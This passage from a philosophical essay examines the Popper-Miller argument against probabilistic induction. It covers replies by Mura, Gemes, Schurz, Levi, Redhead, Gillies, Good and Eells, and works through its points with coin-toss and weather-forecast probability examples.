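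*On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's "Disproof" of Probabilistic Induction* rejects the parallel because the two terms don't measure support for parts of h. "Heads then heads" is one way that a prediction of a head on the second toss could come true. It is more specific than the prediction, and it isn't part of what someone asserts by making it. This reply seems right, but it doesn't rescue Popper and Miller's argument, and the paper goes on to defend a different criticism of them by Redhead. The reply also depends entirely on what counts as a part, since the terms add up exactly in both divisions.

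### Narrower definitions of content

Several philosophers answered Popper and Miller's challenge by counting only some of a statement's consequences as part of its content. Miller traces the first explicit proposal of this kind to Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner in 1987. In their example, a physicist who derives a future solar eclipse from a theory wouldn't list "there will be an eclipse or the sun will explode tomorrow" as a further result, even though it follows.

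Alberto Mura developed Jeffrey's remarks into a general account of "going beyond". In *When Probabilistic Support is Inductive* he uses it to measure the inductive component of a probabilistic inference, and he concludes that typical predictions by enumeration and analogy are purely inductive. Enumeration projects observed cases onto new ones, and predicting the second toss from the first is a very simple example. Mura's approach would therefore presumably class the whole gain of 1/3 as inductive, whereas Popper and Miller find a deductive gain of 5/12 and a loss of 1/12.

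Mura's position requires him to stop identifying a statement's content with its logical consequences, which he is happy to do. He complains that this identification makes a statement about Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo share content with one about the population of Chicago, because both entail the disjunction of the two. Miller isn't impressed by this appeal to intuition, since he thinks intuitive judgements are usually "just dressed-up prejudices". Mura later separated probability from deduction in another way. In *Can Logical Probability Be Viewed as a Measure of Degrees of Partial Entailment?* (2008), he proposes a measure of how far one statement entails another and shows that it doesn't obey the axioms of probability.

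Andrew Elby responded to the challenge in 1994 by arguing that other divisions of a hypothesis are reasonable. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* finds his case convincing. Any division that allows positive support for the part beyond the evidence has to drop Popper and Miller's requirement that this part share no consequences with the evidence, because the evidence can't raise the probability of any statement that meets the requirement. In the coin example, dropping it means accepting that "the second toss lands heads" goes beyond a report of the first toss even though both entail "at least one of the tosses lands heads". Another criterion is then needed for how much overlap is too much. For example, the evidence doesn't entail "the first toss lands heads and it is raining in Vienna" either, but nobody wants to count all of that statement as going beyond the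 evidence.

#### Gemes's content parts

In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes deals with this case by defining *real confirmation* as evidence that raises the probability of the hypothesis and of every part of its content. His reason is that if observing ravens confirmed "all ravens are black" without making it any more probable that the next raven is black, it isn't clear why anyone would be interested in confirmation.

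If every consequence of a hypothesis except a logical truth counts as part of its content, almost nothing passes this test. "If e then h" is part of h unless e entails h, and learning e lowers its probability whenever e was uncertain beforehand and leaves h uncertain. Popper and Miller used this fact against induction, but Gemes uses it, along with some other odd results, against their definition of content. On that definition, for example, a white raven conclusively confirms part of the claim that all ravens are black, namely "all ravens are black or this is a white raven", and a black raven disconfirms another part.

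Gemes's own definition looks at the basic statements from which a consequence is built. A consequence of h is a *content part* only if it has some wording for which h has no stronger consequence that uses only the same basic statements or fewer. Suppose the hypothesis is "both tosses land heads" and the basic statements are the results of the two tosses. "If the first toss lands heads, so does the second" isn't a content part, because "the second toss lands heads" is stronger and uses only one of the two results. "At least one of the tosses lands heads" fails for the same reason. Three content parts remain, and a head on the first toss raises all of them:

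| Content part | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| The first toss lands heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| The second toss lands heads | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Both tosses land heads | 5/12 | 5/6 |

So the first head really confirms the hypothesis. It doesn't really confirm "the first toss lands heads and it is raining in Vienna", because the probability of rain stays at 1/5. Gemes calls this second kind of support mere *content-cutting*, because the evidence establishes one part of the hypothesis without raising the probability of the rest. He agrees with Popper and Miller that such support is deductive, but disagrees about how common it is.

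On his definition, evidence can still make a hypothesis more probable while making part of it less probable. In one of his examples, June's daughters Laura and Sophie have taken the bar exam, and her secretary can remember only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. This rules out the possibility that Sophie passed and Laura failed, so it becomes more probable that both passed but less probable that Sophie passed. June therefore shouldn't be as relieved as she is.

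The main drawback of Gemes's definition is that the parts of a hypothesis depend on the vocabulary used to state it. "Both tosses land heads" is equivalent to "the first toss lands heads and the two tosses match". If the basic statements are "the first toss lands heads" and "the tosses match", the content parts are those two and their conjunction. "The second toss lands heads" is no longer a content part, because expressing it takes both basic statements, and the full hypothesis is a stronger statement that uses only those two. The probability that the tosses match is 5/6 both before and after a head on the first toss. So the evidence really confirms the hypothesis in the first vocabulary but not in the second, although the hypothesis and all the probabilities are the same in both.

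Miller raises the problem of language dependence against theories of partial truth that restrict content in this way, and says that most of them ignore or dismiss it, even though it has been known for more than forty years. A defender of Gemes's approach could reply that the results of the tosses are more basic than whether they match. That's plausible for coins, but logic alone doesn't establish it, and for a scientific theory it may be much harder to say which statements are basic. Popper and Miller's division depends only on which statements entail which, so it is the same in any vocabulary.

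#### Schurz's genuine confirmation

Schurz returned to the problem in 2014 and proposed a notion of *genuine confirmation*. He builds the content of a hypothesis out of *content elements*, which are consequences that can't be rewritten as a conjunction of two shorter statements and have no component that could be replaced by an arbitrary one without affecting whether the hypothesis entails them. The conditional part of h, "the coin is two-headed or the first toss doesn't land heads", is not a content element, because h would still entail it if "it is raining in Vienna" replaced the second half. Content parts are non-redundant conjunctions of content elements. Evidence *fully* genuinely confirms a hypothesis if it raises the probability of every content part that the evidence doesn't entail. *Partial* genuine confirmation requires that the evidence fully confirm at least one such part and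 not lower the probability of any content part.

Schurz's test gives the same answers as Gemes's when the basic statements are the results of the tosses. Heads on the first toss gives full genuine confirmation to "both tosses land heads", but not even partial genuine confirmation to "the first toss lands heads and it is raining in Vienna".

Schurz connects full genuine confirmation with how a hypothesis's probability changes as evidence accumulates. A hypothesis can't be more probable than anything it entails, so if the evidence never raises the probability of one part, the whole can't become more probable than that part was at the start. A long run of heads makes "the coin is two-headed" almost certain, but if the probability of rain in Vienna stays at 1/5, the probability of "the coin is two-headed and it is raining in Vienna" can never rise above 1/5.

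The countersupport that Popper and Miller found doesn't impose a ceiling of this kind. The probability of "if the first toss lands heads, the coin is two-headed" falls from 5/6 to 2/3 after the first head, but it rises to 4/5 after a second and to 8/9 after a third, which is higher than its starting value. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because when the evidence is all three heads, the conditional part is a different statement, "if the first three tosses land heads, the coin is two-headed". But what counts as "beyond the evidence" in Popper and Miller's sense changes with every new observation, and later evidence can support what earlier evidence countersupported.

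Schurz's definition has a drawback similar to that of Gemes's, because the length of a statement depends on the language and on which logical symbols are basic. The definition also can't by itself make evidence relevant to unobserved cases. That depends on the starting probabilities. In the coin example, they make past tosses relevant to the next one because nobody knows which coin is being tossed. If someone were certain from the outset that the coin was ordinary, no number of heads would genuinely confirm for them that the next toss would land heads.

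## Levi's objection and the argument of 1987

Mura, Gemes and Schurz answered Popper and Miller by narrowing the definition of content. In a letter to *Nature* in August 1984, Isaac Levi raised an objection that applies even under the original definition. Popper and Miller wanted to split h so that the support for the parts adds up to the support for the whole. Levi pointed out that other splits also meet this condition.

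### Other splits that add up

Levi gave one alternative, and *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* describes the whole family it belongs to. Each member of the family splits h into "not A" and "h or A", where A can be any statement that entails both "not h" and "not e".

Together these two statements are equivalent to h. If "h or A" is true and A is false, h must be true. Conversely, h entails "h or A", and it entails "not A" because A can't be true when h is. The evidence e also entails "not A", because A can't be true when e is.

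Learning e raises the probability of "not A" from 1 − p(A) to 1. The prior probability of "h or A" is p(h) + p(A), because h and A can't both be true. Its posterior is just p(h|e), because e rules out A. So

s(¬A|e) = p(A)

s(h ∨ A|e) = p(h|e) − p(h) − p(A) = s(h|e) − p(A)

and the two add up to s(h|e) whichever A one picks.

No other split has parts whose support adds up to the support for h. Suppose that x and y together are equivalent to h and that e entails x. By the addition rule from the proof of the theorem, the support for x plus the support for y equals the support for h plus the support for "x or y". Since e makes "x or y" certain, the last term is zero only if "x or y" was already certain before e. Ignoring possibilities with zero probability, this means that y is true whenever x is false. Then A is "not x", and y is "h or A".

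In the coin example, A can be any statement that entails that the toss lands tails. If A is limited to statements about the coin and its first toss, there are four splits.

| A | Factor that e entails | Support | Other factor | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | A logical truth | 0 | The coin is two-headed | +1/3 |
| The ordinary coin lands tails | If the toss lands tails, the coin is two-tailed | +1/6 | The face underneath is a head | +1/6 |
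| The coin is two-tailed | The coin has a head on it | +1/3 | Both faces are the same | 0 |
| The toss lands tails | The toss lands heads | +1/2 | If the toss lands heads, the coin is two-headed | −1/6 |

The bottom row is Popper and Miller's split. Their A is "neither h nor e", which is the weakest statement that entails the denials of both h and e, and therefore the most probable, so their split always gives "h or A" the least support of any in the family. The top row is trivial because it separates only a logical truth from h and leaves h whole. But the two middle rows are reasonable ways to describe a two-headed coin. Someone might well explain that it has a head on it and that both its faces are the same. On that division, the toss does not change the probability of the second claim.

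This works even if the hypothesis doesn't entail the evidence. If h is "the second toss lands heads" and e is "the first toss lands heads", A could be "the ordinary coin lands tails twice", which has a probability of 1/12. Then e raises the probability of "h or A" by 1/4. Popper and Miller's choice for A is "both tosses land tails", which has a probability of 5/12, and with that choice e lowers the probability of "h or A" by 1/12.

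### Why choose that split?

In 1983 Popper and Miller justified their split by pointing out that each factor is the weakest statement that yields h when combined with the other. But every split in the family has this property. To get from "not A" to h, one has to exclude the remaining cases in which h is false, and "h or A" excludes only those. To get from "h or A" to h, one has to exclude A, which is all that "not A" excludes.

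Martin and colleagues also mention that the two factors are probabilistically independent once e is known, so p(h|e) is the product of their posterior probabilities. Again this holds for any A, because the posterior probability of "not A" is 1. They infer that any rise in the probability of h comes solely from the factor that e entails. That's true of Popper and Miller's split, but if one of the factors is "the face underneath is a head", both factors become more probable.

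Popper and Miller's split puts as much as possible into the factor that e entails. It is the only split in the family whose other factor shares no content with e. "The face underneath is a head", by contrast, shares the consequence "the coin has a head on it" with "the toss lands heads", so Popper and Miller can object that some of its support may come from deduction. This is a much better reason for their choice than the one about weakest statements. But it helps only if the place to look for inductive support is statements that share no content with the evidence. They argued for this at greater length in 1987.

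### Levi's principle

Two statements are *equivalent given e* if they have the same truth value whenever e is true. All four statements in the "other factor" column above are equivalent given a toss of heads. Once someone has seen the head, they can't consistently accept "the face underneath is a head" and reject "the coin is two-headed".

Levi held that statements equivalent given e should receive equal inductive support from e, but the difference measure doesn't give them equal support. After the toss, each of the four statements has a probability of 2/3, but their prior probabilities were 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6, so the differences run from +1/3 to −1/6. The ratios of posterior to prior also differ, running from 2 to 4/5. No measure that counts every rise in probability as support and every fall as countersupport can satisfy Levi's principle, because the probabilities of some of these statements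 rise and that of another falls. So if the principle is right, p(h|e) − p(h) doesn't measure inductive support.

This makes Levi hard to place in the debate. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* presents him as denying that Bayesian inference is deduction, while Eells, in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, lists him as trying to improve Popper and Miller's argument. Both descriptions are fair. Levi's letter undermines the claim that one split shows how much of the support is deductive, since in the coin example the factor that e entails can gain anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on A. But it also repairs the argument by offering a way to deny, without relying on any particular split, that the difference measures inductive support. Levi did not oppose induction. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), he treated it as a decision about which conclusions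 to accept, in which people weigh the risk of error against the information they would gain.

Levi (1986) defended the principle at more length in *Probabilistic pettifoggery*, which *Intellectual Mathematics* describes as containing no formulas. The principle gives sensible answers in some cases where the difference measure doesn't. Given that a coin lands heads, "the toss lands heads and it is raining in Vienna" is equivalent to "it is raining in Vienna". The difference measure gives the conjunction support of 1/10 and the rain none. By Levi's principle, both must have the same inductive support, presumably zero, as most people would say of a coin toss and the weather. Similarly, e is equivalent, given e, to a logical truth, so e gives itself no inductive support.

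But the principle doesn't determine how much inductive support a statement gets. Take two tosses of a coin from the bag, where the first has landed heads. These four statements are equivalent given that evidence:

| Statement | Prior | Posterior | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tosses land heads | 5/12 | 5/6 | +5/12 |
| The second toss lands heads | 1/2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |
| The two tosses match | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
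| If the first toss lands heads, so does the second | 11/12 | 5/6 | −1/12 |

A Bayesian could accept Levi's principle and still hold that the inductive support for all four is +1/3, because "the second toss lands heads" is the only one about the unseen toss alone. Someone else could choose a different row. The principle leads to a conclusion about induction only with another premise about which statement in such a group shows the inductive support by itself. Popper and Miller supplied one in 1987.

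### The argument of 1987

The 1987 argument, as Intellectual Mathematics reconstructs it, starts from Popper and Miller's complaint that support is "deductively contaminated" whenever h and e have consequences in common. To isolate any inductive support mixed in with it, they look at statements that share no content with e, and they use Levi's principle to apply what they find there to every other hypothesis:

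1. If pure inductive support exists, it has to show up as support between deductively independent statements.
2. Evidence never supports a statement that is deductively independent of it.
3. "h or not e" is deductively independent of e.
4. "h or not e" is equivalent to h given e, so by Levi's principle the two have the same inductive support.

Therefore, the inductive support for h is never positive. In Popper and Miller's words, "Inductive dependence is counterdependence".

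Popper and Miller wrote that a genuinely inductive dependence "could hardly change" when h is replaced by a different hypothesis that is equivalent to it given e. For this principle they referred readers to Levi's paper of the year before.

This argument is better than the one based on excess content. It doesn't require "if e then h" to be all of h that goes beyond e, so Jeffrey's examples don't refute it. Unlike Gillies's simpler version, it also doesn't require all the support for "h or e" to be deductive.

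Step 2 follows because two statements share no content exactly when their disjunction is a logical truth. For h and e, this means that e is true in every case where h is false, so they are deductively independent exactly when "not h" entails e.

Now suppose that "not h" does entail e. By Bayes's theorem,

p(¬h|e) = p(¬h)/p(e)

which is never less than p(¬h). The evidence can't lower the probability of "not h", so it can't raise the probability of h. Miller gives the exceptions in his 2018 lecture: the probability of h always falls unless e makes h certain or e was already certain. The calculation is the same one that made the two-headed coin more probable after a head. There the hypothesis entailed the evidence, and here the denial of the hypothesis does.

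### Two ravens

Like Hume's loaves, two predictions about different ravens fail the independence condition, because "the first raven is black" and "the second raven is black" each entail that at least one of the two is black.

Most people would nevertheless call these two statements logically independent, because either can be true or false whatever the other is. Miller calls this *complete independence* and contrasts it with *maximal independence*, his later term for deductive independence, in which neither statement contains any of the other's content. No pair can be independent in both ways, because complete independence requires that both statements could be false together, and maximal independence rules that out.

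The philosopher Wesley Salmon claimed in 1967 that a statement entirely about the past is in some sense independent of one entirely about the future. Miller replies that the two statements can't be maximally independent, because their disjunction would then be a logical truth, which is not what Salmon intended. Miller is right, but his point also means that the 1987 condition tests for induction only in cases that Hume wasn't asking about.

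Popper and Miller had a reason not to settle for complete independence, since two statements can be completely independent and still obviously share content. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times. "The first two tosses land heads" and "the last two tosses land heads" are completely independent, since all four combinations of truth and falsity are possible. Yet learning the first raises the probability of the second from 1/4 to 1/2, only because both include a head on the middle toss.

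In 1987 Popper and Miller proved a more general result of this kind, which Miller sets out in his lecture. If three statements a, b and c are completely independent, and completely independent statements must also be probabilistically independent, then at least one of the three has a probability of 0 or 1. The proof applies the requirement of probabilistic independence first to "a and c" with b, and then to "a and b" with "c and b". The first pair gives the conjunction of all three statements a probability of p(a)p(b)p(c). The second gives it p(a)p(b)²p(c), which equals the first only if p(b) is 1 or one of the probabilities is 0. Complete independence therefore can't be a reliable sign that two statements have nothing to do with each other.

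It doesn't follow that maximal independence is the right condition for isolating induction. That condition treats the overlap between the two ravens, which is a disjunction, the same as the overlap between the two pairs of tosses, which is the result of an actual toss. An inductivist needs a condition that tells these apart, and Gemes and Schurz tried to provide one with their definitions of content.

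### Is the countersupport inductive?

Several critics attacked Levi's principle itself. Rodríguez (1987) argued against it in *On Popper-Miller's Proof of the Impossibility of Inductive Probability*. Intellectual Mathematics, which reports finding no other refutation, offers a simpler one. A contradiction is always false, and "not e" is false whenever e is true, so the two are equivalent given e. Learning e leaves the probability of the contradiction at 0 but lowers that of "not e" from 1 − p(e) to 0. In the coin example, the support is 0 for the contradiction and −1/2 for "the toss lands tails".

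By Levi's principle, these statements should have the same inductive support. On the 1987 argument, the −1/2 must be purely inductive, because e and "not e" share no consequences except logical truths. The contradiction must then also have inductive support of −1/2 and, since its total support is 0, deductive support of +1/2. Intellectual Mathematics finds this absurd and rejects the principle, though its author suspects that he has missed something in interpreting the principle.

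Popper and Miller could accept this result. A contradiction entails every statement, including e, and the toss shows that e is true. They already hold that evidence supports part of a hypothesis it refutes.

Popper and Miller have a harder time explaining the fall in the probability of "not e". When the toss lands heads, the probability of "the toss lands tails" falls from 1/2 to 0 because the evidence refutes it, and refutation is clearly deductive. But the two statements count as deductively independent, so by their argument the whole fall must be inductive. This happens because the independence condition excludes only shared consequences, through which deduction can *raise* the probability of h. It doesn't exclude the ways deduction can lower it.

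So the example doesn't have to count against Levi's principle. If the fall in the probability of "not e" is deductive, then "not e" receives 0 inductive support, the same as a contradiction. The premise to give up is step 1, that pure inductive support has to appear between deductively independent statements.

James Cussens reached a similar conclusion in 1996, in *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support*, since the independence condition is itself a deductive relation. His general point is easiest to see by listing the ways in which entailment can restrict support:

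| Deductive relation between e and h | Support that e gives to h |
|---|---|
| e entails h | Never negative |
| h entails e | Never negative |
| e entails "not h" | Never positive |
| "not h" entails e | Never positive |
| None of these | Positive, zero or negative |

Popper and Miller's deductively independent statements are in the fourth row. The last row seems a more natural place to look for support that doesn't depend on entailment, and support there can be positive. The two ravens belong in that row.

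Cussens also denied that deductive relations determine probabilistic support, and showed that support can vary greatly while those relations stay the same. Consider two successive trials, where e is a success on the first and h is a success on the second. All four combinations of success and failure are possible in each of these cases:

- With heads on an ordinary coin, the support is 0.
- With heads on an unknown coin from the bag, it is +1/3.
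- With white balls from an urn of two white and two black, where nobody puts the first ball back, it is −1/6, because the probability of a second white ball falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The logic is the same in all three cases, so it can't explain why the support is positive in one and negative in another. The difference comes from what people know about the coins and the urn.

A critic can also use Levi's principle to argue for the opposite of the 1987 argument's conclusion. Of the statements equivalent to h given e, "h or not e" is the weakest and "h and e" is the strongest, so their supports are the two extremes. The support for "h or not e" is never positive, and the support for "h and e" is never negative. If Levi's principle allows Popper and Miller to infer from "h or not e" that inductive support is never positive, it also allows a critic to infer from "h and e" that it is never negative.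 The reply that *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* gave to Dunn and Hellman, that "h and e" isn't a part of h, doesn't work here, because Levi's principle covers any statement equivalent to h given e.

Popper and Miller would object that "h and e" repeats the evidence, so its support is partly deductive. The objection is sound, but "h or not e" is also deductively connected to the evidence, since its denial entails e. Neither statement isolates inductive support, and the natural prediction that the second toss will land heads lies between them in logical strength.

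### Miller's later defence

Miller continued to identify the excess content of h with the conditional "if e then h". In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), he points out that this identification wasn't original to him and Popper, and that it had attracted little criticism until they used it against inductive logic. He defends it on the ground that "if e then h" is the least that someone who already accepts e can add in order to accept h as well.

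He also raises a formal problem with it, which he and Popper had mentioned in 1987 and no one else had remarked on. For some theories, there is no weakest addition that produces a given stronger theory. The example comes from set theory, whose standard axioms, known as ZF, can't be reduced to a finite list in the same language. Mathematicians often add the axiom of choice, which allows them to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, and call the result ZFC. The axiom of choice isn't the weakest addition that gives ZFC, because it shares some consequences with ZF, such as that every finite set can be well ordered. Miller shows that there is no weakest addition, so ZFC has no excess content over ZF in his and Popper's sense.

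He calls this "a little disturbing". It doesn't affect ordinary scientific evidence, because the conditional always exists when the evidence has a finite set of axioms. But it counts against the requirement that excess content duplicate nothing in the evidence. Mathematicians know what they add to ZF when they adopt the axiom of choice, yet the requirement implies that the question of what they add has no correct answer.

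Miller's other response was to change the measure. In 1986 he and Popper had defined the *deductive dependence* of h on e, which Miller later called *contraprobability*:

q(h, e) = p(¬e|¬h) = (1 − p(h ∨ e))/(1 − p(h))

Since Miller measures content by 1 − p, this is the proportion of h's content that e also contains. It equals 1 when e entails h and 0 when the two are deductively independent. For the two-headed coin and a toss of heads, it equals 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 3/4.

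Miller recommends this measure because ordinary probability doesn't fit with maximal independence. Learning one of two statements that share no content normally makes the other less probable, though one might expect it to have no effect. In 1987 he and Popper took this to show that inductive dependence is always negative. In the 2018 lecture he treats it as a conflict between logic and probability, which calls for a different measure of how far one statement is deducible from another. This reading of the theorem is more modest and fits better with the view that the evidence and the conditional have nothing in common.

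Contraprobability may be a good measure of shared content, but it can't replace support as a measure of what people learn from evidence. For example, the contraprobability of "it is raining in Vienna" given "this fair coin lands heads" is 1/2, even though the toss has no bearing on the weather.

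## Is support for an entailed statement deductive?

The objections from Jeffrey and Levi both concern the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. One version of Popper and Miller's argument avoids that subject and relies on premise 4, that the evidence e gives "h or e" purely deductive support because e entails it. Gillies proposed this version in 1986, and philosophers were still debating it in 1990. He was answering a criticism based on a more general fact about support.

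### Support that does not reach a consequence

In *On the impossibility of inductive probability*, Redhead (1985) pointed out that Popper and Miller's result involves evidence that supports a hypothesis while countersupporting something the hypothesis entails. He also argued that other ways of dividing a hypothesis are reasonable, and *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* accepts this argument.

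Evidence can make it more probable that the two-headed coin was drawn while making something that follows from drawing it less probable. A consequence is always at least as probable as the hypothesis that entails it, both before and after the evidence. But support is a change in probability, and if a consequence starts out much more probable than the hypothesis, its probability can fall while the hypothesis's rises.

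Suppose someone adds a second two-tailed coin to the bag, making four coins in all. The hypothesis is still "the two-headed coin was drawn", which now has a prior probability of 1/4. It entails "both faces of the coin are the same", which has a prior probability of 3/4 because three of the four coins have matching faces. A toss then lands heads. Two of the three heads in the bag belong to the two-headed coin, so the probability of the hypothesis rises to 2/3. The toss also rules out both two-tailed coins, leaving the two-headed coin as the only one with matching faces, so the probability of matching faces falls to 2/3.

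The reason is that a consequence c can be true in two ways, with h or without it. So the support for c has two terms:

s(c|e) = s(h|e) + s(c ∧ ¬h|e)

The second term is the change in the probability that c is true and h is false. In the four-coin bag, this is the change in the probability that the coin is two-tailed, which drops from 1/2 to 0. The support for matching faces is therefore 5/12 − 1/2 = −1/12. In the original bag, with only one two-tailed coin, the support is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

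In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms its consequences. Anyone who measures support by changes in probability must reject this rule. Take the hypothesis "the coin is two-headed and it is raining in Vienna", where the chance of rain is 1/5 whatever the coin does. In the original bag, a head doubles the hypothesis's probability from 1/15 to 2/15. The hypothesis entails that it is raining in Vienna, so by Hempel's rule the head would support rain. The same argument works with almost any other statement in place of the rain. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) credits the philosopher Clark Glymour with the argument that, under Hempel's rule, everything would confirm everything as long as one thing is confirmed.

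Bayesians shouldn't be embarrassed that evidence can support a statement without supporting everything the statement entails. If support always extended to consequences, a coin landing heads would be evidence of rain, because it supports the statement "the coin landed heads and it will rain", which entails that it will rain.

### Is the theorem just a case of this?

*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* credits Redhead with noticing the connection and argues that it goes deeper than he said. The transitivity paradox is that a hypothesis can get more support than something it entails. The conditional part of h is a consequence of h, so the paradox occurs whenever evidence supports h and countersupports the conditional part.

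Because the support for h is the sum of the support for its two parts, the conditional part gets negative support exactly when the entailed part gets more support than h does.

If support adds up in this way, at least one of the two parts of a supported hypothesis must get less support than the whole. A head supports h, the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed, by 1/3. If each part also got at least 1/3, their total would be at least 2/3, but it has to be 1/3. The same holds for any two consequences whose support adds up to that of a supported hypothesis, so the shortfall isn't specific to induction.

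The essay assumes that h entails e and that e supports h, but the connection doesn't depend on either assumption. Since the support for the entailed part is never negative, the conditional part never has more support than h. This holds even for the forecast of rain in Vienna, where h has support 0 and the conditional part has support −2/5.

The essay concludes that the theorem looks a little trivial and hides the real issue, which is how support behaves. That seems fair as a comment on the mathematics, but it doesn't refute Popper and Miller, who could take the paradox as further evidence that changes in probability don't measure inductive support. The essay itself calls the paradox a meaningful criticism of the measure. The paradox does rule out concluding, from the fall in the conditional part alone, that h gets no inductive support. For example, a head gives some reason to believe that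 the coin is two-headed, even though it makes matching faces less likely.

### Gillies's short version

Gillies argued from the sum of the two terms rather than making that quick inference. He reasoned that if the support for "h or e" is purely deductive, any inductive support must be in the other term, which is never positive.

He could say the same about the four-coin bag. The two-headed hypothesis is equivalent to "the coin has a head on it" and "both faces are the same" taken together. When the toss lands heads, the probability of the first claim rises by 1/2 and that of the second falls by 1/12, so the hypothesis gains 5/12. Of the two claims, only the one that the toss proves has become more probable. Redhead's observation explains how the second claim can become less probable while the hypothesis becomes more probable, but on its own it doesn't show that any of the hypothesis's gain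 was inductive.

Gillies does need a reason to use Popper and Miller's division and not one of Levi's. Suppose the bag holds two two-headed coins, two ordinary ones and one two-tailed one. If a coin drawn at random from the bag lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises from 2/5 to 2/3, a gain of 4/15. The probability that it has a head on it rises from 4/5 to 1, a gain of 1/5, and the probability that both its faces are the same rises from 3/5 to 2/3, a gain of 1/15. These two gains also add up to 4/15. The result of the toss entails that the coin has a head on it, so by Gillies's reasoning the support for that claim is purely deductive, and the remaining 1/15 might be inductive.

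Gillies's best reply is that the strongest consequence of h that the toss entails is "the toss lands heads", not "the coin has a head on it". One can be sure that no deductive support remains only after removing the support for that stronger consequence. This reply is reasonable, and it lets Gillies do without premise 5, but he then has to rely entirely on premise 4. If even some of the support for "h or e" is inductive, we can't infer whether h has inductive support from the fact that the other term is never positive.

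Good (1987) took Redhead's side in *A Reinstatement, in Response to Gillies, of Redhead's Argument*. The philosopher Charles Chihara then debated the matter with Gillies in *An interchange on the Popper-Miller argument* (Chihara and Gillies 1988).

Good had opposed the argument from the start. He wanted his 1984 letter to *Nature* to be titled "The Inevitability of Inductive Probability", but the editor deleted the title and made other changes, as Good recorded in a reference three years later. In that exchange, Good, Jeffrey and Levi discussed other ways of factoring a hypothesis, and Popper and Miller defended their own factoring in their rejoinder. Good's later criticism is more relevant to premise 4 because it concerns what happens to the entailed part when the evidence goes against the hypothesis.

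### Supporting part of a refuted hypothesis

Good (1990), in *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument*, applied Popper and Miller's reasoning to evidence that undermines a hypothesis and found that the result seemed absurd. He observed that "h or e" follows from e whatever h is, whether e supports h, is irrelevant to it, or refutes it completely.

For example, when a toss of heads refutes the two-tailed hypothesis, the entailed part still gains probability. Good asked whether we must say that the toss refutes only the conditional part of the hypothesis. He didn't believe that Popper and Miller would use "such an absurd mode of expression".

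Intellectual Mathematics replies that this way of speaking isn't absurd. It gives the example of Euclidean geometry, where evidence against the parallel postulate doesn't undermine the theorems that don't depend on it.

In a more ordinary case, someone predicts that two tosses will both land heads (h), and the result is heads then tails (e). The prediction failed, but its claim about the first toss was correct. That claim is equivalent to the entailed statement "h or e", because the first toss lands heads exactly when the tosses land either heads-heads or heads-tails.

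The reply works less well for irrelevant evidence. Intellectual Mathematics argues that if h and e are unrelated, they have no consequences in common, so the content of "h or e" is in effect empty. That is true only if "unrelated" means deductively independent in Popper and Miller's sense. Rain in Vienna and a coin landing heads are unrelated in the usual sense, but they share the consequence "rain or heads", which is certain once the coin lands heads. So Good's suspicion is justified here. According to premise 4, the toss gives purely deductive support of 2/5 to part of a weather forecast.

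Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, examined the supposedly deductive part of the support, which he noted earlier replies had not made their main subject. The support for the entailed part is 1 − p(h ∨ e), which is positive unless "h or e" was already certain. According to Intellectual Mathematics, Townsend objected that if this number is deductive support for h, then practically any evidence deductively supports any hypothesis, including one that the evidence refutes or one that contradicts itself.

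If the hypothesis is a contradiction, such as "the first toss lands both heads and tails", Gillies's reading gives the same split as the 1987 argument. A head on the first toss gives the hypothesis deductive support of +1/2 and inductive support of −1/2.

Popper and Miller could again answer that a contradiction entails everything, including what the toss shows to be true. This answer works as long as the 1/2 is support for "*h* or *e*". But Gillies wants to use the 1/2 to explain where the support for *h* comes from. Nobody would ordinarily say that a head gives any reason, deductive or otherwise, to believe that the toss landed both ways. If the 1/2 isn't a reason to believe *h* here, calling the same term the deductive reason to believe *h* in other cases needs further argument.

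The arithmetic allows one to treat the two terms as a gain of 1/2 and a loss of 1/2 that cancel. It also allows the mirror-image account that Dunn and Hellman gave, so it doesn't show which terms are deductive and which are inductive.

### Two forecasters

Eells made the most detailed case against premise 4 in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*. He set aside the dispute over excess content and asked only whether e's support for "h or e" is purely deductive. His argument uses the two cases already mentioned, in which the countersupport for the conditional part is the same but the total support is positive in one and negative in the other.

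He suggested reading them as the beliefs of two people about the same statements. To make them concrete, let h be "it will rain in Vienna tomorrow" and e be "the wind blows from the west today". Two forecasters give these probabilities to the four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| West wind and rain | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| West wind and no rain | 0.2 | 0.2 |
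| No west wind, and rain | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No west wind and no rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both forecasters give a west wind a probability of 0.5, and they give rain a probability of 0.6 if the wind is from the west. But without a west wind, the first gives rain a probability of 0.4 and the second gives it 0.8.

The wind then blows from the west:

| Statement | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
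| It will rain | 0.5 to 0.6 (+0.1) | 0.7 to 0.6 (−0.1) |
| Rain or a west wind | 0.7 to 1 (+0.3) | 0.9 to 1 (+0.1) |
| If there is a west wind, it will rain | 0.8 to 0.6 (−0.2) | 0.8 to 0.6 (−0.2) |

The west wind supports rain for the first forecaster and countersupports it for the second. Eells reasons that both forecasters are considering the same statements, so e, h and all their combinations stand in the same deductive relations for both. It therefore seems natural to say that the wind's deductive support for rain is the same for both. The support for the conditional part is also the same, at −0.2. If total support depended only on these two, it would be the same too. Total support differs, so Eells concludes that something nondeductive must differ between the forecasters, and the only term that differs is the support for the entailed part.

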